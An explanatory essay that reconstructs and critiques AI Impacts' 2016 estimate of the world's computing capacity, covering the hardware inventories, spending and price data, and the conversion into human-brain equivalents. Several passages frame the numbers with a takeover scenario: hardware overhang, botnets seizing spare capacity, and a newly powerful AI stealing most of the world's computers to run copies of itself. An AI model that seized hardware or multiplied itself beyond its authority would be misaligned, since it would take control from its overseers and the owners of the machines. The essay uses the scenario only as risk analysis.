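# AI Impacts' 2016 estimate of the world's computing capacity

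## What was known about the world's computing capacity before 2016?

*Global computing capacity*, a February 2016 page by the small research group AI Impacts, estimated that all the world's computers could together perform about 2 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 floating-point operations per second at the end of 2015. Based on the median estimate of the human brain's computing power that the group knew of, this hardware could have run 200 to 1,500 human-like minds. The wiki copy of the page (AI Impacts, 2016), dated 16 February 2016 and last updated in April 2020, carries a notice that its contents are out of date and may have been wrong even for 2015.

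Katja Grace and Paul Christiano started AI Impacts in 2014. It grew out of an experiment in ranking philanthropic causes by structured argument, and then turned to the risks of artificial intelligence. The group collects evidence on the likely effects of human-level AI, intended for AI researchers, philanthropists and policy-makers. It is interested in the world's stock of hardware because it worries about timing. *Hardware overhang*, by AI Impacts, describes a case in which enough machines to run many powerful AI systems already exist when someone first writes the software. Owners could then divert those machines to the new software, and one such system would quickly become a large number of them, depending on how much hardware there is.

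### Units, and two meanings of "how much computing"

A floating-point operation is an arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores with a movable decimal point. FLOPS is the number of these operations a machine performs per second. A GFLOPS is 10^9 FLOPS, an exaFLOPS is 10^18 and a zettaFLOPS is 10^21. The 2016 estimate is between 0.2 and 1.5 zettaFLOPS, which is roughly 6,000 to 44,000 times the speed of the fastest supercomputer of early 2014, China's Tianhe-2, which ran at about 3.4 × 10^16 FLOPS.

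The older measurements use instructions per second (IPS), or millions of them (MIPS). An instruction is a single step that a processor carries out. It may fetch a number from memory without doing any arithmetic, while one instruction on a graphics chip may do many calculations at once, so the ratio of IPS to FLOPS (floating-point operations per second) varies from chip to chip. AI Impacts called IPS "similar to FLOPS" and treated the two as equal. Every comparison between the 2007 inventory and the 2015 estimate depends on that simplification.

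A more important distinction is between installed capacity, which is what all existing machines could compute if they ran at full speed all the time, and effective capacity, which is what they actually compute. Hilbert and López (2012), in *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute*, illustrate the gap with four broadband customers who have connections of 1, 2, 3 and 4 megabits per second. Their installed capacity totals 10 megabits per second, but each line carries data only a few per cent of the time, so their combined traffic averages 0.3 megabits per second.

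The same paper estimates that PCs, phones and other general-purpose computers used 6% to 9% of their installed capacity over the two decades to 2007. This overstates actual use, because it counts a machine as fully busy for as long as people report using it, even though a laptop showing a page of text uses almost none of its capacity.

### Hilbert and López's inventory

Martin Hilbert of the University of Southern California (USC) and Priscila López of the Open University of Catalonia made the only detailed count of the world's computing capacity available in 2016. *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, first published in *Science* in 2011, tracked 60 technologies from 1986 to 2007. Only some of these were computers, because the paper also measured storage and communication, including vinyl records and postal letters. Their 2012 paper revised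 some of the figures slightly.

For each type of machine, Hilbert and López estimated the number in the world and the speed of one machine, multiplied the two, and added up the results. They drew on more than 1,100 sources, about 300 of them on computation, including the TOP500 list of supercomputers and two long-running records of computer performance. López and Hilbert (2012) describe their computation figures as "maximum installed capacity" in the 300-page appendix, *Methodological and Statistical Background on The World’s Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate*. They reported effective capacity only for communication, because they lacked good enough usage statistics for the rest.

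Their totals for computation, from the 2012 paper, follow. The yearly growth rates come from dividing each total by the one before it.

| Year | Installed capacity of the world's computers | Average yearly growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 730 tera-IPS (7.3 × 10^14) | |
| 1993 | 22.5 peta-IPS (2.25 × 10^16) | 63% |
| 2000 | 1.8 exa-IPS (1.8 × 10^18) | 87% |
| 2007 | 196 exa-IPS (1.96 × 10^20) | 95% |

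Anyone who looked at this series in 2014 would have seen growth that was still speeding up when the data stopped.

Most of that growth came from specialized chips inside other devices. Hilbert and López distinguish general-purpose computers, whose users decide what they compute, from application-specific computers, which are chips that do one kind of task inside another device. The first group includes PCs, servers, phones, games consoles and pocket calculators. The second includes the signal processor in a CD player, the microcontroller in a microwave oven, and the graphics processor (GPU) that draws the picture on a monitor. Between 1986 and 2007, general-purpose capacity grew by 61% a year and application-specific capacity by 86%, so the general-purpose share of the total fell from 41% to 3%. Microcontrollers supplied most of the world's computing until the mid-1990s, and GPUs supplied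 most of it after that.

Hilbert and López say that their count of the second group is incomplete. Application-specific hardware is too large and varied a category to count in full (in theory, they note, every dice cup is an application-specific random number generator), so they counted only three prominent kinds of chip. This was enough to show, as they intended, that application-specific capacity exceeded general-purpose capacity and that the gap was widening. As a world total, 196 exa-IPS therefore leaves some hardware out.

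The label "application-specific" also caused some confusion later, because writers who used the inventory to think about AI tended to shorten it to "ASICs" (application-specific integrated circuits). That term usually means chips hard-wired for one job, such as mining bitcoin, which are of little use for anything new. But GPUs dominated the category, and Hilbert and López noted that their parallel structure made them better than ordinary processors at a range of complex algorithms. A good part of the 97% could therefore have been put to other work, though the microcontrollers in microwave ovens could not.

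### Naik's extrapolation to 2014

The next attempt came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, which hired Vipul Naik to gather the available data. MIRI's *The world's distribution of computation (initial findings)*, a blog post of February 2014, lists three reasons for the work. MIRI wanted to know how quickly a government or company could expand its computing for a push towards human-level AI, and how much computation a government could restrict if it saw such a push as a threat. It also wanted to know how much spare capacity a government or a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) could obtain by running existing machines near 100%. MIRI called the work "quick and dirty", a starting point for something more thorough, and nobody vetted it independently.

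Naik gave two figures because the question was about spare capacity. Naik guessed that the world's machines were computing at 0.1 to 10 zettaFLOPS, and that they could reach 10 to 1,000 zettaFLOPS (10^22 to 10^24 FLOPS) if all of them ran at full capacity. Naik added that this would take a prohibitive amount of energy and could not be sustained.

Both rely on data from Hilbert and López, whose series had ended seven years earlier. Their *Science* figure for general-purpose computers was 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second in 2007, with a doubling time of 18 months. Naik used these numbers to estimate that the 2014 figure would be 15 to 50 times larger. The notes include no count of machines after 2007.

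### The global-wealth puzzle

Two years later AI Impacts tried to use the full-capacity range and found that it implied something absurd. Grace (2016), in *Mysteries of global hardware*, a blog post of 7 March, laid the problem out as a short calculation. Naik had reported that application-specific capacity was growing by about 85% a year, so by early 2016 the total should have tripled, to between 3 × 10^22 and 3 × 10^24 FLOPS. AI Impacts had priced the cheapest hardware at about $3 per GFLOPS, a figure it later came to doubt. Multiplying the two gives:

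3 × 10^22 to 3 × 10^24 FLOPS × $3 × 10^-9 per FLOPS ≈ $10^14 to $10^16

According to Credit Suisse figures, total global wealth was about $2.5 × 10^14, so computers would have made up between 40% and 4,000% of it.

Grace checked two other explanations before blaming the hardware estimate. The first was that most computing took place in huge projects that paid far less than $3, but the price data already included supercomputers, and Titan, a large American machine built from GPUs and ordinary processors, did not seem to be cheaper for its speed than its parts. The second was that the wealth figure was wrong, but comparing the yearly cost of the hardware with the world's yearly output produced roughly the same anomaly. The remaining possibility was that Naik's range was too high, and Grace noted that the world's spending on hardware did not look nearly large enough to pay for that much computing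 capacity.

A reader asked whether the paradox already existed in 2007, and on 11 March Grace added a check. At about half a cent per MIPS, Hilbert and López's total of 2 × 10^14 MIPS comes to roughly a trillion dollars, or 1.5% of 2007 gross world product (GWP, the world's total economic output). That share is not odd, so the problem arose in the step from 2007 to 2014.

Grace attributed this mainly to Naik's having extrapolated growth rates from a period when computing was expanding very fast. That is probably part of the explanation, but it can't account for the upper end of Naik's range. The application-specific trend amounts to six doublings in seven years, which would raise the 196 exa-IPS of 2007 to about 1.3 × 10^22 IPS. The top of Naik's range is 10^24, about 80 times higher.

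The rest more likely comes from confusing computing capacity with the computing actually done. Naik introduces the 6.4 × 10^18 as Hilbert and López's estimate of the computations "actually done" in the world each second, and gives the two ranges immediately afterwards. But Hilbert and López had measured installed capacity. They write in the abstract of the *Science* paper that humankind "was able to" carry out that many instructions, and the appendix states explicitly that the figure is for capacity. If people used 6% to 9% of that capacity, the general-purpose machines of 2007 were executing about 4 to 6 × 10^17 instructions per second. The mistake was easy to make. Hilbert's own university, USC, wrote in its press release for the study, *How Much Information Is There in the World?* (2011), that the world's general-purpose computers "computed" 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second.

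Naik does not show how the ranges came about, but the numbers elsewhere in the notes fit together in a suggestive way:

- 6.4 × 10^18 times 15 to 50 gives about 1 to 3 × 10^20 for general-purpose computers in 2014.
- Dividing by their 3% share of the total gives about 3 × 10^21 to 10^22 for all computers.
- That is 3 to 10 zettaFLOPS, inside Naik's range for computation being done, and the full-capacity range is that range times 100.

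A factor of 100 would correct for idle time if computers were busy 1% of the time, and Naik cites a guess by the inventor Ray Kurzweil that home computers use 0.1% to 1% of their capacity. But the correction would be unnecessary for a figure that already assumed machines running at full capacity. This is an interpretation of Naik's notes, which don't show the multiplication, and it could be wrong. Another passage supports it, a list of rough magnitudes in which Naik puts the world's actual general-purpose computing near 1 zettaFLOPS and the amount possible at full capacity near 100. Hilbert and López's figure for installed capacity, multiplied by Naik's 15 to 50, is only 0.1 to 0.3 zettaFLOPS.

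Correcting the slip makes the puzzle much smaller but doesn't remove it. If installed capacity in early 2014 was 3 × 10^21 to 10^22 FLOPS, tripling it, as Grace did, and pricing it at $3 per GFLOPS makes the hardware worth around 12% to 38% of global wealth. Starting from the 196 exa-IPS total and using the faster application-specific growth gives about 45%, slightly above the bottom of Grace's range. These shares are still strangely high, given that the world had about 1.5% of one year's output invested in computers in 2007. Either the growth of the 1990s and early 2000s had slowed sharply after the inventory ended, or a GFLOPS cost much less than $3.

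Grace chose the slowdown, and called it a further puzzle because nobody at AI Impacts could say what had caused it. A new count of the world's machines would have helped, but none existed. AI Impacts instead multiplied spending on hardware by the performance that a dollar buys. Hilbert and López had pointed out this method, which doesn't require counting devices, and James Short and colleagues had used it for company servers in 2011.

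## How did AI Impacts reach its figure, and do the steps hold?

The calculation needs only three inputs. AI Impacts put the world's spending on hardware in 2015 at "very roughly" $300 billion to $1,500 billion, used the $3 per GFLOPS that it had found in April 2015, and assumed that a machine lasts about three years. It then went through four steps:

1. Dividing $300–1,500 billion by $3 per GFLOPS gives 10^11 to 5 × 10^11 GFLOPS, so the hardware bought in 2015 could perform 10^20 to 5 × 10^20 FLOPS.
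2. Three years of purchases at that level give 3 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOPS.
3. AI Impacts thought that its simplifications made this too high on balance, though probably by less than a factor of four. Dividing the bottom by four gives 7.5 × 10^19.
4. Hilbert and López had already counted about 2 × 10^20 IPS in 2007, and the world's stock of hardware had probably not shrunk since. AI Impacts therefore raised the bottom to 2 × 10^20.

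The two ends of the published range, 2 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOPS, come from different methods. The low end is the 2007 inventory with no growth added. The high end is the highest spending figure divided by the lowest price per FLOPS, with no allowance for error.

AI Impacts divided the bottom of its range by four but did not lower the top. That makes sense if the right correction could be anything from none to a factor of four, because the range then covers every case. But AI Impacts expected the true figure to be lower than its first result. Dividing both ends by four would have given 2 × 10^20 to 3.8 × 10^20, and most of the published range lies above that.

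### How much did the world spend?

AI Impacts took its spending figures from sources that disagreed. The data company Statista had expected computer hardware spending of $418 billion in 2012, but another Statista series began at $987 billion in 2013 and reached $1,075 billion in 2015. AI Impacts could not explain the jump. A third Statista forecast, for 2016, came to about $447 billion. For 2009, a press release carried by Reuters gave $193 billion and Statista gave about $320 billion, so AI Impacts suspected that Statista counted more kinds of product. The top of AI Impacts' range, $1,500 billion, is 40% above the largest of these figures, presumably as a margin for error.

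Figures from two market research firms suggest that AI Impacts' range was reasonable, if wide. Gartner (2016) put 2015 spending at $662 billion for devices and $171 billion for data center systems, a total of $833 billion. In an earlier release, Gartner (2016) defined devices as PCs, light laptops, mobile phones, tablets and printers. The total includes network equipment and some devices that compute very little, but it leaves out games consoles, which made up a quarter of the world's general-purpose capacity in 2007 according to Hilbert and López (2012). At $3 per GFLOPS, three years of spending at Gartner's level would buy about 8 × 10^20 FLOPS, near the middle of AI Impacts' range.

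The other firm, Forrester, had a much lower figure. According to Fortune, Forrester estimated that spending on PCs, tablets, servers and other hardware fell 7.6% in 2015, to $356 billion. But Forrester's *Global Tech Market Will Continue To Grow At 4%-5% Rates* describes its market as purchases by business and government, so the figure leaves out the phones and laptops that consumers buy. A world total close to $300 billion therefore looks too low.

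### Why faster growth means less hardware

Multiplying one year's purchases by three is correct only if people bought as much computing power in 2013 and 2014 as they did in 2015. If purchases were growing, the earlier years added less. With yearly growth g, three years of purchases come to

1 + 1/(1 + g) + 1/(1 + g)^2

times the latest year's. At 86% a year, the rate at which application-specific capacity grew before 2007, this is 1 + 0.54 + 0.29 = 1.83. The hardware bought in 2015 would then imply a total of 1.8 × 10^20 to 9 × 10^20 FLOPS.

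AI Impacts pointed out that, counterintuitively, faster growth in purchases implies a smaller total today. The estimate starts from the latest year's purchases, so the faster they grew, the smaller the earlier ones must have been. People normally expect fast growth to mean more of something now because they project forward from a past amount.

AI Impacts admitted that the three-year lifetime was a guess. Its *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023) uses an average lifetime of three years for its low estimate and six for its best guess. The next table shows the total in each case as a multiple of the latest year's purchases.

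| Yearly growth in FLOPS bought | Hardware lasts 3 years | Hardware lasts 6 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 25% | 2.44 | 3.69 |
| 86% | 1.83 | 2.11 |

The assumptions about growth and hardware lifetime don't introduce much error. AI Impacts eventually concluded that capacity had grown by at most 25% a year. At that rate, correcting for growth lowers the estimate by less than a fifth, and a six-year lifetime would more than offset that reduction.

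### What an average dollar bought

Dividing by $3 is a bigger problem, because it treats almost all of the money as buying the cheapest computing on the market. In AI Impacts' *2015 FLOPS prices* (2018), which reproduces the research behind the $3, six combinations of a GPU with an ordinary processor (CPU) cost $3.22 to $4.17 per GFLOPS, while CPUs alone cost $11 to $354. The supercomputer Titan cost $5.51, and others cost as much as $95. Renting computing power over the internet for three years cost around $160 even on an optimistic estimate. GPUs also reach their full speed only on very regular calculations that split into many parallel parts.

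Most buyers were not looking for cheap FLOPS. Mobile phones were the largest part of device spending according to Gartner (2015), and the price of a phone also covers its screen, battery and radio. The $3 per GFLOPS covers only processors. In AI Impacts' own comparison, a complete rack server cost 36% more than the four processors inside it ($30,000 against $22,000). If the average dollar bought computing at the cheapest CPU price plus that mark-up, the real price was about $15 per GFLOPS and the estimate was five times too high. An allowance of up to a factor of four was therefore not especially cautious, given AI Impacts' own 2015 prices.

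The bottom of the range has a different weakness, because the inventory behind it is measured in instructions per second. Hilbert and López (2012, part 2) used Dhrystone MIPS, an old benchmark that favours some processor designs over others, because its statistics were the easiest to find. For GPUs and supercomputers, they converted FLOPS to MIPS. AI Impacts then treated the total as FLOPS, counting each instruction as one floating-point operation. Naik (2014) had noted that the comparison still needed a conversion rule.

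One processor in AI Impacts' price research, Intel's Core i5-4430, gives a rough idea of the size of the error. Earlier researchers had listed it at 607 MIPS per dollar, apparently using a price of $48, which implies a speed of about 29,000 MIPS. AI Impacts suspected that the $48 was a mistake, but multiplying by the same price still recovers the speed. The chip reached 15.7 GFLOPS on a benchmark, so it executed roughly two instructions for each floating-point operation. If that ratio held for all processors, the bottom of the range would be 10^20 FLOPS, but it may well not hold for GPUs, which supplied most of the 2007 total.

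### The $3 price

The errors so far mostly make the estimate too high. The price itself may have made it far too low.

AI Impacts collected GPU prices again two years later, and its *Current FLOPS prices* gives a range of $0.03 to $3 per GFLOPS for November 2017. The low end is based on theoretical peak speeds listed on Wikipedia, which AI Impacts believed to be between slightly optimistic and ten times too high. Prices had surely not fallen 10- to 100-fold since 2015, so AI Impacts concluded that the difference "must be due to error and noise", but could not say where all of it came from.

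In January 2018, AI Impacts added a warning to its 2015 price research. Later records implied that GFLOPS prices had been below $1 since 2008. The two sets of measurements were not fully comparable, but AI Impacts did not expect this to produce such a large gap, and it left the conflict unresolved. It checked the $0.03 minimum again for *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), and the figure held up. It also offered $20 on Facebook to anyone who could find a cheaper GPU, and nobody claimed the money.

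Some of the gap probably comes from precision, which is how many bits the chip uses to store each number. The 2015 research used the LINPACK and DGEMM benchmarks, which test double-precision arithmetic (64 bits per number). The lowest prices from 2017 are for single precision (32 bits). Many GPUs are much slower at double precision because games don't need it. AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) gives a difference of up to 32 times. The double-precision prices from 2017 were $0.30 to $0.80 at theoretical peak speed, and if real speeds were several times lower, the real prices would not be far from $3. AI Impacts did not offer this explanation, and it would not make $3 the right price here. A count of the world's FLOPS has to use one precision, and single precision gives a much larger number.

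The table below repeats the calculation at lower prices, before applying the allowance in step 3 and the 2007 minimum in step 4. The third column shows growth from the 2007 inventory over nine years, the period AI Impacts used. The last column shows the yearly cost of hardware with a total capacity in Naik's range of 10^22 to 10^24 FLOPS, as a share of GWP.

| Price per GFLOPS | Three years of purchases (FLOPS) | Yearly growth since 2007 | Yearly cost of Naik's range |
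|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 3 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 | 5–25% | 13–1,300% |
| $1 | 9 × 10^20 to 4.5 × 10^21 | 18–41% | 4–420% |
| $0.30 | 3 × 10^21 to 1.5 × 10^22 | 35–62% | 1.3–130% |
| $0.03 | 3 × 10^22 to 1.5 × 10^23 | 75–109% | 0.13–13% |

All of these rows use purchase prices. The hourly prices that AI Impacts published in 2017 do not follow from its purchase prices. Spreading $3 per GFLOPS over the 26,280 hours in three years gives $1.1 × 10^-4 per GFLOPS-hour, but AI Impacts gave a tenth of that.

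At $1 the estimate triples, to between 9 × 10^20 and 4.5 × 10^21 FLOPS. Dividing the low end by four gives 2.3 × 10^20, which is already above the 2007 inventory, so step 4 would no longer change anything. The last row is hard to believe as a world total, because even its low end is over seven times AI Impacts' later estimate for all GPUs and TPUs (Google's AI chips) in 2023. Chips at three cents per GFLOPS may have existed, but the average price was higher.

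Cheaper hardware also weakens AI Impacts' argument against Naik's range, which it rejected because the machines would cost at least 13% of GWP a year. At $1, the low end of that range costs $3.3 trillion a year, or 4% of GWP, which is still more than twice the highest spending figure. At $0.30 it costs $1 trillion, which the world may have spent. The high end is unaffordable at every price in the table. AI Impacts found it reassuring that its own estimate came to only 0.3–1.9% of GWP, but the 1.9% is the $1,500 billion it started from, divided by GWP.

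### The missing growth

If the world had 2 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOPS at the end of 2015, its capacity had grown by a factor of 1 to 7.5 since 2007. AI Impacts spread this growth over nine years and got 0% to 25% a year. Over eight years, the upper figure would be 29%. Either is far below the 61% and 86% a year that Hilbert and López had found for the two kinds of computer. AI Impacts suggested that growth may have slowed because hardware prices were falling more slowly, or because people had cut their spending as extra hardware no longer brought them much benefit.

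There is good evidence for the first. In the same 2017 study of trends, AI Impacts found that the cheapest GPU prices were falling tenfold every 10 to 16 years, compared with about every four years over the previous quarter century. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, which covers 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, found a somewhat faster rate, with FLOPS per dollar doubling every 2.5 years. Most of the earlier studies it lists, which looked mainly at CPUs, found a doubling every 1.5 to 2.5 years. As yearly gains in FLOPS per dollar, tenfold in four years is 78%, tenfold in 10 to 16 years is 15–26%, and Epoch AI's rate is 33%.

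The evidence for a fall in spending is weaker. Gartner and Forrester both recorded declines in 2015, but Fortune's report on the Forrester figures attributed part of the expected recovery to exchange rates, and Forrester expected business spending to return to its 2014 level by 2017. Spending seems to have been roughly flat, in which case capacity would grow only as fast as the amount of computing a dollar buys.

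This allows a check that doesn't depend on the disputed price. If the 2007 stock of 196 exa-IPS grew by 15–33% a year for eight years, it reached about 6 × 10^20 to 1.9 × 10^21 IPS by the end of 2015. That overlaps the upper part of AI Impacts' range and the lower part of the range at $1. Any error in the 2007 inventory, including the IPS problem, also affects this check, and the check ignores any shift in spending towards GPUs, which would raise the result.

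The $3 price made the slowdown look worse than it probably was. In Grace's check on the value of hardware in 2007, a MIPS cost half a cent, or $5 for a billion instructions per second. If an instruction counts as a floating-point operation, the price fell only from $5 to $3 over the next eight years, and with flat spending the world could not have added much hardware. At the slower rate of decline that AI Impacts found in 2017, the price would have fallen from $5 to between $0.80 and $1.60 over the same period.

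A price of $1 per GFLOPS therefore fits the other evidence better than $3 does. It raises the implied growth to 18–41% a year, which is still well below the earlier rates. Growth of 86% a year for nine years would have brought capacity to about 5 × 10^22 FLOPS. Even if buyers had spent $1,500 billion a year, they could have reached that level only by paying less than nine cents per GFLOPS on average. Growth very likely slowed after 2007, mainly because prices were falling more slowly.

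### The out-of-date notice

In the notice on the 2016 page, AI Impacts attributes the possible errors to "new information that we are yet to integrate" and refers readers to the 2023 estimate for GPUs and TPUs. AI Impacts must have added at least that reference after the last update that the wiki copy records, in April 2020.

The notice does not specify the new information. It is probably the price records, because AI Impacts had known since 2017 that they conflicted with its $3 figure, and they change the result by a factor of three or more. AI Impacts may also have had in mind the later GPU sales figures, which the 2023 estimate uses in place of total hardware spending.

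## How many human minds did the hardware amount to?

AI Impacts then converted its hardware estimate into a number of minds. In a blog post of 4 September, *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?*, Grace (2016) starts with a familiar scenario in which a newly powerful AI steals most of the world's computers and runs its own software on them. How frightening this is depends on how much hardware exists and how efficiently it can produce intelligence. Grace had an estimate of the amount of hardware but not of its efficiency, because nobody had built a general AI.

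She used the human brain as a stand-in. Brains produce intelligent behaviour, so their efficiency must be within the possible range, and one data point is better than none. Some kinds of AI might also be roughly as efficient as a brain, most obviously a brain emulation, or upload, which is software that reproduces the workings of a brain.

### The division

AI Impacts knew of estimates of the brain's computing power ranging from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 FLOPS, with a median of 10^18. Dividing the world's computing capacity by the median gives the published estimate of 200 to 1,500 minds.

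The table repeats the division for the lowest and highest brain figures. It also gives the cost of the hardware for one mind at AI Impacts' price of $3 per GFLOPS, and how long the larger number of minds would take to reach 7.4 billion, the world's population in 2016.

| Brain's computing power | Minds at the end of 2015 | Hardware cost per mind | Years to 7.4 billion at 25% growth | Years at 86% growth |
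|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^13 FLOPS | 7 million to 50 million | $90,000 | 22 | 8 |
| 10^18 FLOPS | 200 to 1,500 | $3 billion | 69 | 25 |
| 10^25 FLOPS | 0.00002 to 0.00015 | $30 quadrillion | 141 | 51 |

AI Impacts noted that, on the median figure, using every computer to run minds would have increased the number of minds in the world by at most 0.00002%. Even 50 million minds would be only about 1% of humanity. On the highest figure, all the world's computers could not have run one thousandth of a mind.

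Grace wrote that, on the median result, someone who seized all the world's hardware would gain about as many minds as a project that spends a few hundred million dollars a year on wages, such as Facebook. (For 1,500 minds, $300 million a year is $200,000 each.) She concluded that this "would really be something", but that it would not dwarf everything else in the world. The comparison only works for seized hardware, since hiring people would be cheaper than buying hardware at a cost of $3 billion per mind.

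The number of years in the table is ln(7.4 × 10^9 ÷ starting number) ÷ ln(1 + growth rate). Grace looked 50 years ahead but warned readers not to trust projections that long. At 25% a year, 1,500 minds would become about 100 million in that time. She thought that would make an incredible AI research project, but it is still far below the world's population. The 25% was the top of AI Impacts' range for growth since 2007, and she thought it implausible that 86% growth would last. If hardware cost $1 per GFLOPS instead of $3, the starting number could be as high as 4,500 and growth as high as 41% a year. At those values, the minds would outnumber people after about 42 years.

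The caption of Grace's chart swaps the hardware labels, giving "high" as 2 × 10^20 FLOPS and "low" as 1.5 × 10^21. The swap matters a little because she picked the line with median brains and "high" hardware as the most plausible, and starting from the wrong end of the range moves that line by about nine years.

### Where the brain figures come from

AI Impacts' estimates of the world's computing hardware span a factor of 7.5, while its estimates of the brain's computing power span a factor of about 300 billion, so the number of minds depends almost entirely on which brain estimate is used.

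The median and the highest figure both match entries in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They estimated the computing power needed to emulate a brain in real time at different levels of detail, by multiplying the number of parts by the operations per part and the updates per second. Participants in their workshop thought these three levels the most plausible:

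- A spiking neural network needs 10^18 FLOPS. The software tracks 10^11 neurons and the 10^15 connections between them, and updates them 1,000 times a second.
- Electrophysiology needs 10^22 FLOPS. The software divides the neurons into 10^15 compartments and works out the electrical state of each one 10,000 times a second.
- The metabolome needs 10^25 FLOPS. The software also tracks about 100 chemicals in each of 10^16 compartments.

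The full list runs from 10^15 FLOPS, for a model of whole populations of neurons, to 10^43 for one that follows single molecules. These numbers are rough, and the one for spiking networks seems to contain an error. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, pointed out that it doesn't fit the method. Multiplying 10^15 connections by 10 operations and 1,000 updates a second gives 10^19 FLOPS, and the hardware would then amount to only 20 to 150 minds.

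AI Impacts made its own estimate from how fast the brain moves information. It expressed this speed in traversed edges per second (TEPS), the number of links a computer follows each second while searching a large random network. In a brain, the links are synapses, the connections between neurons. *Brain performance in TEPS* multiplies 1.8–3.2 × 10^14 synapses by an average of 0.1 to 2 signals per second, which gives 0.18–6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. *Brain performance in FLOPS* then converts this to 0.9–33.7 × 10^16 FLOPS, using the typical ratio of TEPS to FLOPS in eight supercomputers. AI Impacts had not investigated whether brains have a similar ratio, and the brain's ratio may well be different because engineers designed those supercomputers largely for fast arithmetic.

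Comparing the brain with software that does a similar job gives lower figures. In *Power and Presence* (1998), Moravec compared the edge and motion detectors in the human retina with computer vision programs and put the retina at 1,000 MIPS. Scaling up by 100,000 for the whole brain gives 100 million MIPS, or about 10^14 FLOPS if an instruction counts as one operation. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler made a similar comparison with neural networks that recognize images, transcribe speech and translate, and concluded that a machine with 10^15 FLOPS exceeds the brain's basic functional capacity. Both estimates assume that the rest of the brain resembles the parts that software can already imitate, which is why Carlsmith gave this method less weight.

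### Emulating a brain or matching its work

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to reproduce the brain's inner workings, while Moravec and Drexler estimated the computing power needed to do the brain's work by any means. The first figure can be far larger. A reader of AI Impacts' page on FLOPS gave the example of a few large molecules surrounded by a couple of thousand others. Simulating them in real time takes a very powerful computer, although they do no more meaningful computation than an old Z80 microprocessor, which is easy to emulate.

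Grace's median therefore suits uploads better than it suits AI in general. Joseph Carlsmith's report is the better source for an AI that only has to perform as well as a person. Carlsmith wrote it for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts, and asked how many FLOPS would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a brain can. Carlsmith found estimates of 10^13 to 10^17 plausible and thought it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, given the right software. Carlsmith put the chance that more than 10^21 are needed at under 10%.

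An amount of computing power that is enough may be more than the minimum needed. Carlsmith compares the problem to building a brick bridge when the only example nearby is made of steel. Calculating how many bricks could do the job of the steel gives a sufficient number, but a cleverer design might use far fewer.

At 10^15 FLOPS per mind, the world's hardware at the end of 2015 could have run 200,000 to 1.5 million minds, a thousand times Grace's median result. Although that is at most 0.02% of humanity, 1.5 million workers on a single project would be very different from a few hundred million dollars' worth of staff. Grace's conclusion that the result would not be overwhelming is therefore much less secure on this figure.

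### Newer estimates

Later work has not settled the question, partly because papers assume different firing rates. *More than MACs* (2025) uses an average of 0.7 signals per second and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, which implies 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^14 synaptic operations per second. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) assumes that neurons fire as fast as they physically can, 1,000 to 2,000 times a second. It estimates 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.72 × 10^18 FLOPS, and 6.24 × 10^18 by another method.

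The distinction between effective and installed capacity also applies to brains, and Hilbert and López compared computers with the brain's maximum capacity. According to them, the world's general-purpose computers in 2007 could carry out as many instructions per second as the maximum number of nerve impulses in 64 people, which implies a maximum of 10^17 impulses per second per person. In 1999, the computers had matched a single brain.

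Other recent authors start from the middle of the range. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, raises Carlsmith's 10^15 to about 3.2 × 10^16 FLOPS for the hardest tasks, on the grounds that the brain is unusually efficient. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, uses 10^16, with a range of 10^15 to 10^17, and calls the figure a rough yardstick rather than a claim about minds.

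The next table divides AI Impacts' 2015 hardware by each of these estimates, counting one synaptic operation as one FLOP.

| Estimate | FLOPS per brain | Minds on the 2015 hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10^14 | 2 million to 15 million |
| AI Impacts, from TEPS | 9 × 10^15 to 3.4 × 10^17 | 600 to 170,000 |
| Carlsmith, plausible range | 10^13 to 10^17 | 2,000 to 150 million |
| *More than MACs* | 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^14 | 290,000 to 21 million |
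| *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, main method | 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.7 × 10^18 | 120 to 17,000 |
| *GATE* | 3.2 × 10^16 | 6,300 to 47,000 |
| Sharma | 10^15 to 10^17 | 2,000 to 1.5 million |

Five of the seven rows start above 1,500, so the 2016 median looks too pessimistic about AI that does human work, though it may still be too optimistic about uploads. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain", because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful emulation needs. They expect even a simplified human emulation to need a large cluster, though not one more powerful than xAI's Colossus, which could in theory exceed 10^20 FLOPS at low precision. If one emulation took 10^20 FLOPS, the 2015 hardware could have run between 2 and 15 emulations.

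### Objections to counting in brains

The reader with the Z80 example also called FLOPS a meaningless measure of the brain, which has no fixed clock and does not fetch and decode instructions. Carlsmith's approach avoids most of this problem because it assumes only that enough arithmetic can produce the same outputs as the brain from the same inputs, not that the brain itself does anything like floating-point arithmetic. The objection still applies to the claim that a brain "performs" 10^18 FLOPS, and Carlsmith also finds the idea of a single equivalent figure unclear.

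In practice, the world's chips may not be suited to doing what a brain does. Carlsmith assumes ample memory and fast communication, and warns that his estimates don't show which actual computers could match a brain. In 2005 Eugene Izhikevich simulated a network with 10^11 neurons and 10^15 synapses on 27 processors. Storing the connections would have taken about 10,000 terabytes, so the program regenerated them at every step, and simulating one second of activity took 50 days.

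The gap between processing speed and the speed of moving data has since grown. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak processing speed has risen about threefold every two years, while bandwidth has risen 1.6-fold for memory and 1.4-fold for the links between chips. They say memory and these links now limit simulations of mammal brains more than processing does.

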